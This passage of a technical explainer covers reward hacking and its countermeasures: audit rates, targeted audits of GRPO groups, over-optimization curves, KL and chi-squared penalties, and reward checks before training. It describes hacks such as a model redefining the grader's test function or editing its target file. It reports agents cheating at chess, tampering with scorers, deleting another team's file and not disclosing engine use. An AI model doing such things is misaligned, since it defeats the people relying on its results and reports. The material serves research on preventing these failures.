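The lie still gets Artem better odds, but the smaller stakes outweigh this benefit. He can get around this by pointing out that the amounts are tiny and suggesting that they scale up the bet. Baani may see no harm in this, since she also expects to gain from the larger bet. Artem then risks the same $2.80 as an honest bettor and expects to gain almost twice as much. (The post multiplies the stakes by 7.37 and says that this costs Artem nothing extra, but it would raise his stake to about $4.61.) The bettors can prevent this by agreeing on the maximum bet before either states a probability, and then keeping to the amounts the algorithm gives.

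The same weakness could arise in training, although none of these experiments tested it. The payoffs from He and colleagues depend on t, which the prompt sets. If the model could choose t, it would always choose 0, because (p − t)/(1 − t) falls as t rises. Similarly, if Damani and colleagues' reward applied to every claim in a long answer, the model could earn more by adding obvious facts, because it would control the number of claims even though each one was scored honestly.

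### How often audits must catch cheating

Payoffs can also depend on the chance of detection. Suppose undetected cheating earns a, honest work earns h on average, and cheating earns c when an audit exposes it. If audits expose it with probability q, cheating earns (1 − q)·a + q·c on average. This is less than h only if

q > (a − h)/(a − c)

With a = 1, h = 0.4 and c = −1, the break-even detection rate is 0.6/2, or 0.3. Cheating is then a bet that risks 1.4 to gain 0.6, at decimal odds of 1.43, and it is worthwhile if the chance of escaping detection is above 70%.

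A larger penalty lowers the detection rate the designer needs.

| Reward for exposed cheating | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (same as honest work) | 100% |
| 0 | 60% |
| −1 | 30% |
| −5 | 10% |
| −11 | 5% |

Here q is the share of cheating that audits expose, which is lower than the share of answers they check. If audits check a third of the answers and detect 90% of the cheating in them, q is 0.3.

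The break-even rate also depends on the task. With c = −1, the rate is 10% when honest work earns 0.8 and 45% when honest work earns 0.1. A single audit rate can therefore deter cheating on easy tasks but not on hard ones. Similarly, a single pair of weights can favor attempts on easy prompts and shortcuts on hard ones.

False accusations also do more harm when penalties are large. If audits wrongly flag 5% of honest answers as cheating, the break-even rate rises only from 30% to 33.5% with a penalty of −1. With a penalty of −11, it almost doubles, from 5% to 9.8%, and honest work earns −0.17 on average.

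### Choosing what to audit

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *Multi-Reward Hacking*) studies how to use a limited number of audits in GRPO training. In one task, the model solves programming problems from the website LeetCode. A simple check runs tests on the model's program, but the program can define its own test function, which the grader then runs instead. In the other task, Countdown-Code, the model combines given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. A stronger check exposes both hacks, but the designer may not have the resources to run it on every answer.

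On the LeetCode task, an answer that passes the quick check earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. If an exposed hack also earned 0.5, the break-even detection rate would be 100% on a problem the model can't solve honestly, because h is 0.5 there too. Li, Wang and colleagues instead use a penalty they call "reflected", which places an exposed hack as far below an ordinary failure as a successful hack is above it. The exposed hack then earns −2.5, which lowers the break-even rate on such a problem to 50%.

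The penalty also reverses the training signal. In a group of 16 answers with four hacks and twelve honest failures, unaudited hacks score 2.25 above the group's mean and the failures score 0.75 below it. If an audit catches the hacks and they receive 0.5, all 16 answers earn the same reward and the group provides no training signal. If the hacks receive −2.5 instead, they score 2.25 below the mean and the failures score 0.75 above it.

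The designer should first check the groups with the fewest passing answers, because GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage the rarer it is in its group. For example, suppose four groups have 2, 5, 9 and 14 passing answers, and the budget covers a third of these 30 answers, or ten checks. The designer checks all the passing answers in the groups with 2 and 5, then checks all those in the group with 9 with probability 3/9, so that the expected number of checks is ten.

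Li, Wang and colleagues prove that this order minimizes the total advantage left on hacks if the benefit of each check never rises with the number of passing answers in the group. The proof covers methods that audit whole groups, select them only by their number of passing answers and give every exposed hack the same reward. It also covers only a single update, so the order needed testing in actual training.

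### Results and costs of the audits

The researchers started from models that already hacked in about a quarter of their training answers and trained them for another 40 steps. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B hacked the LeetCode task in the last ten steps. Ranges cover three runs.

| What the audits checked | Reward for an exposed hack | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 53.4% |
| A third of passing answers, chosen individually at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% |
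| A third of passing answers, whole groups in random order | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third of passing answers, groups with the fewest first | −2.5 | Near zero |
| All passing answers | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% |
| All passing answers | −2.5 | None |

These results fit the break-even rule. Random audits exposed about a third of the hacks, below the 50% needed to deter hacking on problems the model couldn't solve. Even checking everything did not eliminate hacking when an exposed hack received the same reward as an honest failure.

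Auditing the groups with the fewest passing answers removed hacking within about ten steps. It needed 53% as many checks as auditing groups in random order. The audit budget was a share of passing answers, so it shrank as hacking stopped. On new problems, models trained this way hacked at most 0.3% of the time, compared with 49% to 62% after random group audits. However, they weren't detectably better at solving the LeetCode problems.

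A designer can also audit answers at random and increase the penalty to offset the undetected hacks. On Countdown-Code, undetected hacks earned 1.2 and the intended penalty was −0.8. Li, Wang and colleagues audited 28% of passing answers and set the penalty to −5.94, which gives hacks an average reward of −0.8. This reduced hacking to below 1%, but the models solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with targeted audits.

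Checking every passing answer with the −0.8 penalty stayed within about two points of targeted audits, so the loss probably comes from the noise of rare, very large penalties. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) finds that auditing a subset of answers can be enough to oppose hacking, but similarly warns that low audit probabilities make individual corrections unreliable.

Targeted audits also need a minimum budget. On LeetCode, checking 20% of passing answers was enough to suppress hacking, but at 10%, hacking remained at 40% and 45% in two runs. Raising the penalty to −11.5 at the lower budget helped only temporarily. Hacking fell to 2% about halfway through training, rose to 10% by the end and reached 45% when training continued for ten more steps. By the break-even rule, a penalty of that size still requires a 20% detection rate on problems the model can't solve. Multiplying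 the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 suppressed hacking at the 10% budget, though this result comes from a single run.

With a fixed audit order, a hack is safest in a group where most answers pass. When exposed hacks earned 0.5 and audits covered only some groups, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passing answers rose from about half to more than 80%. The reflected penalty stopped hacking before it could spread this way, but training started when only a quarter of answers were hacks. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test whether hacking returns in longer runs or whether the method works on larger models. They also assumed the stronger check is reliable, and they acknowledge that training would push the model toward any blind spots in the check.

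## How the optimizer's skill changes the outcome

The same reward weights can produce good behavior from one optimizer and bad behavior from a better one. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for passing a test, and honest work passes 60% of the time. An exploit can also pass the test, but it is worth nothing to the designer. If the exploit works in 55% of attempts, honest work earns more. If further training raises this to 65%, the exploit earns more, and the true value of the model's behavior falls from 0.6 to 0. Designers testing the reward function on the less skilled model would not have seen this problem.

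Skill can also protect the designer. If the same training raised the success rate of honest work to 70%, the exploit would still earn less reward than honest work. The outcome depends on whether the optimizer improves faster at honest work or at the exploit.

### Larger models and sudden drops

In an early systematic test, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each faulty reward, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and then scored the policies by the true reward.

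| Fault in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right components, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing components | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right component, measured over too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, cars from a ramp had to merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp, but the cars on the ramp never completed their commutes. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition. The true reward had shown little sign of it in the smaller networks, so a designer who extrapolated from them would have missed it.

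Wrong weights did the least harm of the faults in this experiment. Penalizing acceleration too little in the traffic task, or counting health too little in the pandemic task, did no harm even with the largest networks. However, optimizers can also gain skill through longer training. When a Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but the true reward eventually fell in longer training runs. Four cases are also too few to show that wrong weights are usually harmless, and the language models in earlier sections often collapsed when trained with them.

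Better tuning can have a similar effect to a larger network. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes a simulated cheetah that exploited its physics simulator after researchers tuned the training algorithm's settings.

Most of Pan and colleagues' faulty rewards were positively correlated with the true reward, including several that failed. The correlation was weaker in fully trained policies than in those from early in training. A reward can therefore track the designer's goal well across ordinary behavior and still fail on the unusual behavior that a strong optimizer finds.

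### Why the highest score is usually too high

Stronger optimization magnifies errors even when there is no exploit to find. Suppose a scoring model adds or subtracts 1 point at random, and a designer uses it to choose between two answers that are each worth 5. There is a 75% chance that at least one answer scores 6, so the winning score averages 5.5. With four answers, it averages 5.875. The scores are right on average, but the highest one tends to belong to an answer whose error was positive.

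In this method, called best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the designer keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows a more realistic case, in which the answers differ in quality. True quality and scoring error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column adds a scoring flaw, where one answer in 1,000 is a fake that scores 10 but has a true quality of −2.

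| Answers compared | Winning score, no fakes | True quality of winner, no fakes | True quality of winner, with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

Without fakes, half of the winning score is error, but true quality keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normal, the share of the winning score's excess over the average that reflects real quality is

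Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

This share is always positive, so random error alone makes the winner worse than its score suggests but never makes more selection harmful. If some answers are fakes, a scoring system that looks sound when choosing from 16 or 100 answers selects bad ones when choosing from 1,000, because only the larger set is likely to contain a fake.

### Over-optimization curves

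To find out where real reward models turn harmful, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard they had optimized. They used the KL divergence, the same quantity that a KL penalty charges for. If the reference model gives answer y a probability of π₀(y) and the new policy gives it π(y), the divergence is

KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The KL divergence between a new policy and the original is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as the new policy favors answers that were rare under the original. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

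Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements required, so a model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its judgments served as the truth, and the team used them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team then optimized against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true score followed these curves:

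best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. An optimizer that reaches four times the divergence at the peak therefore loses everything it gained. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

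Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true score, but policy size mattered much less. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the divergence at which the true score peaked and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score were both almost the same. This complicates Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks did more harm. In Gao's experiments, how far the optimizer moved the policy mattered more than the policy's initial capability.

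Some newer training methods learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods. In this case, the smaller, less capable models exploited simple features such as length more than the larger ones did.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then applied best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the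 number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a rule in which the gain is proportional to M. (A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%.)

Their theory explains why data helps so slowly. If true quality has a standard deviation of σ and the policy may move a divergence of K from the reference model, the average gain is at most

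σ·√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Allowing K to grow beyond the logarithm of pM cannot raise the limit any further, but it gives the optimizer more room to exploit errors. The rule has so far passed tests only with a model as the judge, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

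### The KL penalty as a margin

A KL penalty does part of the job of a bookmaker's margin, because it makes small errors in the reward less worthwhile to exploit. With a penalty coefficient of β (unrelated to the β in Gao's curves), training maximizes

average reward − β · KL

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds a constant λ to enforce this and sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

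R(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging, with c for all the terms that are the same for every answer, gives

ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β + c

To compare a shortcut with normal behavior, write this equation for each and subtract. The constant c cancels:

ln(π(shortcut)/π(normal)) = ln(π₀(shortcut)/π₀(normal)) + (R(shortcut) − R(normal))/β

Suppose the shortcut starts out one millionth as likely as normal behavior. The two become equally likely when the left side is zero, which requires a reward advantage of β · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. The table shows how often the best policy takes the shortcut when β = 0.01.

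| Reward advantage of the shortcut | How often the policy takes it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.015% |
| 0.10 | 2.2% |
| 0.138 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 77% |
| 0.20 | 99.8% |

A shortcut with an advantage of 0.05 has little effect, but one with an advantage of 0.20 takes over almost completely, so the penalty works somewhat like a margin of 0.138. The boundary is gradual, though, and the protection grows slowly with rarity. Making a shortcut a thousand times rarer, from one millionth to one billionth as likely as normal behavior, raises the advantage it needs only from 13.8β to 20.7β.

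A small weight on the wrong feature can have a large effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a faulty reward as a weighted sum of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose two answers are equally acceptable, but one scores 1 point higher on the spurious feature. If that feature has a weight of 0.1 and β is 0.01, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to the other.

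The formula describes the result of perfect training, which a weak optimizer may never reach. A training run that samples 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million shortcut. A run that samples 10 million will almost certainly produce it, and the algorithm can then reinforce it. Part of the safety seen in a short run may therefore come from its length rather than from the penalty.

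GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation before weighing them against the KL term. In a group with only two reward levels, this makes the gap between their advantages at least 2, however small the difference in reward. With β = 0.01, that gap is far above 13.8β, which is 0.138. The division can therefore remove the penalty's protection against small errors. This follows from the two formulas, but no experiment here tested it directly.

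*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training on a checker that makes mistakes. Without a penalty, the policy ends up giving only good answers or only bad ones. Any positive penalty coefficient prevents this, but if the coefficient is small, nearly all the answers can still be bad. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that if the coefficient is small and the network cannot represent the ideal policy, training may concentrate on a handful of answers that pass the check and lose the variety of the original model.

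In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty kept the policy from moving as far but did not change the true score at any given divergence. A designer could have achieved the same result by stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### When rare rewards are enormous

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is sometimes wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true value plus an error and examines how often large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of its exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size increases.

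Suppose the reference model gives an answer with an error of about t with probability 1/t². A policy can raise its average reward by 10 by giving answers with an error of 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behaving like the reference model. The reference model gives such answers one time in a million, so the divergence between the two is about 0.08. If the policy instead gives an answer with an error of 1,000,000 one time in 100,000, the average reward still rises by 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.00015. With ever larger and rarer errors, the policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence, while its true value stays the same.

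If the chance of an error of t instead falls exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the trick stops working. Giving an answer with an error of 1,000 in 1% of cases then produces a divergence of almost 10, and choosing rarer errors does not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit.

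Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a Llama model were approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards and found none that would defeat the penalty. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the proof also requires independent errors, and they think real errors probably are not independent. They also note that the policies in their proof are not the only ones that score well, so training on a heavy-tailed reward need not find them.

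A weighted sum of components that each score 0 or 1 cannot have this problem, because its errors cannot exceed the sum of the weights. The problem could arise with an uncapped component, such as a reward proportional to a program's speedup, because a program that skips the work may appear a million times faster than one that does the work. Capping the component removes the enormous errors, but an ordinary shortcut can still win if its advantage is large compared with β.

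### A stricter charge for rare behavior

*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when a new policy does things the reference policy rarely does. The chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over what the new policy does, where π and π₀ are the probabilities of that behavior under the new and reference policies. Consider a new policy that takes a shortcut 1% of the time, when the reference policy takes it one time in a million. The KL divergence is about 0.08, and the square root of the chi-squared divergence is 10. If the reference policy takes the shortcut only one time in a billion, these rise to about 0.15 and 316.

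The argument for this charge is a guarantee about the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the designer's reward and the true one under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

With r = 0.9, a measured gain of 2 and a chi-squared divergence of 9, the true gain is at least 0.77. If the divergence is 25, the bound falls below zero and no longer guarantees a true gain. To use the formula, a designer has to estimate r, which requires some way to measure the true reward on ordinary behavior.

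The method compares the states that policies lead to as well as their actions at each step. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the base policy step by step, but over a day takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), using the best of several penalty coefficients for each method.

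| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Faulty reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Faulty reward, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Faulty reward, chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

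Both penalties prevented the disasters in the second row. The chi-squared penalty did much better on the insulin task, where the KL penalty failed to improve on the base policy. For the language model, the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. No penalty came close to the true reward in the pandemic task, so staying near familiar behavior can also prevent most of the possible improvement.

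### Stopping at a target

Another approach is to stop rewarding a component once more of it would do harm. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of this method, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. The designer trains policies to maximize the reward without a penalty, then plots the measured reward against the true reward. The proxy point is the measured reward at which the true reward starts to fall. In the 2025 version, the designer repeats the process and uses the most cautious value, because the point varies between runs.

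A second round of training then targets the proxy point instead of the highest possible reward. The algorithm treats this target as a constraint and automatically adjusts the weight on the reward so that the policy reaches the target while staying close to the reference model. Like a bookmaker's stake limit, the target restricts the gain from exploiting an error but doesn't correct the error.

To find the proxy point, the designer has to measure the true objective, at least in trial runs. The point may also depend on the optimizer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a higher true score than best-of-n sampling before over-optimization set in, so a target set using one method may be wrong for another. *Correlated Proxies* objects that constraints merely replace the problem of designing a reward with that of choosing constraints and weights. Automatic weights can also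 react too late, as in Li and colleagues' math experiments, where a self-adjusting rule failed to reverse a collapse.

### Ability to exploit and tendency to exploit

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grew larger, unless developers took countermeasures. Some later evidence fits this. Palisade Research had language models try to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them, an experiment Ward (2026) describes in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted to hack the game in 36% of its runs, while the later o3 hacked it in 88%. But o3 never won a game fairly, so it gained nothing from honest play. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a UK government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks.

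More recent measurements show that models can be highly capable without cheating often. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
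|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using.

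Skill alone doesn't determine the cheating rate, since GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, is not near the top. The rate depends on both whether a model can find and carry out an exploit and whether it tends to do so when it can. A low rate could mean that a model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but seldom uses it.

A small experiment suggests the second explanation for OpenAI's Astra models. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an Astra model that it was being tested on its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking. In five further runs, the model never used the engine, and it lost. Its ability to exploit the setup had not changed, so the difference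 must lie in how it understood the task. Hoang argues that the first instruction was ambiguous for a model trained to use tools. If so, some of the apparent cheating was a reasonable reading of the rules.

Separating the two properties requires tests in which an exploit is definitely available. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable exploits into coding tasks and varies how much the instructions reveal about them. This can show whether a warning prevents only the exploits it describes or others as well.

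The tracker's results do not contradict Pan and colleagues' findings, because the two studies varied different things. Pan and colleagues trained larger networks on the same faulty reward. Gray Swan compared finished models whose developers had trained them in different ways, and no faulty reward reinforced the cheating during the test.

A model that rarely cheats may cheat more after training on a reward that favors cheating. In the KL formula, the model's tendency to cheat determines the shortcut's starting probability, while its ability affects how much reward the shortcut earns. For example, if a model cheats 0.8% of the time before training, cheating becomes as common as honest work once it earns 4.8β more reward, about a third of the advantage a one-in-a-million shortcut needs. With β = 0.01, an advantage of 0.048 is enough.

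## Checks on a reward function before any training

A designer can find many faults in a reward function before training by calculating the reward it assigns to a few examples of behavior. This check requires only the reward function, the examples and someone's judgment of which examples are better.

| Check | What it needs | Procedure | Passes if | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference order | Two behaviors that people clearly rank | Add up the reward for each | The better behavior earns more | Behaviors nobody thought to compare |
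| Indifference point | A safe option, and a gamble that can succeed or fail | Find the chance of success at which both earn the same | That chance matches the risk people accept | Errors in the assumed outcomes |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A person's ranking of a dozen or so behaviors | Count the pairs that the reward puts in the same order | The score is near 1, with no serious reversal | How much each reversal matters |
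| Reward distance | A second reward that the designer trusts | Measure how closely the two agree | The distance is near 0 | Situations missing from the sample |
| Loop test | A behavior, and the same behavior with a pointless repetition | Compare the two totals | The repetition adds nothing | Loops nobody thought of |

### Crashing or staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reward, ten of them in detail. For each of the ten, they tried to compare the reward for a car that stays parked with the reward for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would choose the parked car, so it should earn more.

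They could estimate both totals for nine of the reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the higher total to the crash. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, adds 1 for each meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a crash that does the maximum damage, which is equal to the reward for 0.02 millimeters of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes halfway along a 1-kilometer route gets a total reward of 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

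A reversal proves that the reward has a flaw, but the size of the gap doesn't show how serious the flaw is. Ties can also reveal a flaw. If the reward is proportional to the fraction of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service.

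### Indifference points

The other two reward functions put the crash below the parked car, as they should, but this doesn't reveal how much risk of crashing they accept. To find out, Knox and colleagues added a third drive, in which the car reaches its destination, and solved for p in

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a drive, and p is the chance of success at which setting off and staying parked earn the same on average. In their example, a crash earns −10, staying parked −5 and a successful drive 10. The equation becomes −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), so p = 0.25, and the reward favors driving whenever more than one trip in four succeeds. Compared with staying parked, driving is a bet that risks 5 to win 15, at decimal odds of 4.00.

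Distance per collision is easier to compare with human driving. At p = 0.25, the car completes one trip for every three crashes, or a third of a trip per crash. If the route is 1 kilometer long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 kilometers per collision.

The same calculation gives these results for the two real reward functions.

| Task | Crash | Parked | Success | p | Km per collision |
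|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.835 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 0.962 | 1.02 |

(The article prints the second crash total as −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its value of p matches −2,342.)

The second function is the most cautious of the nine, but it still favors driving over staying parked when the car crashes about once per kilometer. That is 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. A successful trip earns only about 89 more than staying parked, so the function would need a crash penalty of about 4.5 million, instead of the current 2,300 or so, to favor driving only when the car crashes no more often than those drivers.

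Knox and colleagues had to assume many of the speeds, route lengths and other details behind these totals, but the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion.

A large crash penalty could prevent the car from learning to drive, but that is a problem with how to train the car, and a lenient penalty would still favor dangerous driving once training is complete. A beginner crashes often, so the training algorithm may correctly find that driving isn't worth the risk and settle on standing still. Language models that stop attempting hard problems do so for much the same reason. Knox and colleagues suggest two remedies, neither of which they tested. Training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or the designer can start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

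The check also needs a figure for the risk people accept. For driving, this figure comes from accident records, and elsewhere it can sometimes come from prices. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every component of a driving reward in money, which would remove the need for separate weights.

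Reading the list of components can reveal other faults. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded a style of driving instead of its results. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A designer can also count the same outcome twice, as when one component penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

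With more than a few examples, a designer may want a single measure of how well the reward agrees with people's judgments. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A trajectory is a record of everything a system did from start to finish. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by their totals. The coefficient is

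TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and Q the number in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y those that tie only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the formula is simply (P − Q)/(P + Q). A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that the reward reverses every pair.

Suppose a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Setting off with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash then earns 4 on average, so the reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked. A person would probably rank it below. If so, the two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives a Kendall rank correlation of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

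The only reversed pair is the one that matters for safety. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, so the same reversal would leave the coefficient at 0.97. A designer should therefore read the list of reversed pairs as well as the score.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does adding potential-based progress rewards, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation, as two answers to the same prompt do.

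Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reward-based training. They used Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid game in which an agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions after seeing what they believed was an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories.

| Information shown | Chose the better reward | Reported workload (1–7) |
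|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient added | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and chart added | 95% | 1.83 |

These differences are large, but the test favored the coefficient. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the game's own score and used the same score to decide which reward was better, so a participant could do well just by picking the function with the higher coefficient. The study shows that people can make good use of a reliable coefficient, but it doesn't show that rankings made by people produce one.

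*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with 11 practitioners. One of the researchers judged pairs of video clips by eye, and participants then set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Everyone could see the total reward for each clip, but only six participants also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042, one-sided).

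With groups this small, one person can change the result. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so in a group of five, one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. A second person with the same success would have doubled the average. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

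The coefficient may be more useful for screening large numbers of reward functions. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and used a version of the coefficient to discard the least promising before training. Each full training run of the game's existing champion agent takes about ten days, so discarding a bad reward early saves a lot of computing. However, the preferences came from another AI model that compared earlier agents, so that model's mistakes could affect which rewards were discarded.

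### Distance from a trusted reward

Sometimes a designer has a good reward that takes too many resources to use throughout training. A substitute that takes fewer resources should agree with it as closely as possible. Comparing their values directly doesn't measure this agreement, because two rewards can assign very different values and still favor the same behavior.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) to solve this problem. Its first step removes any potential-based progress rewards. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

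R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

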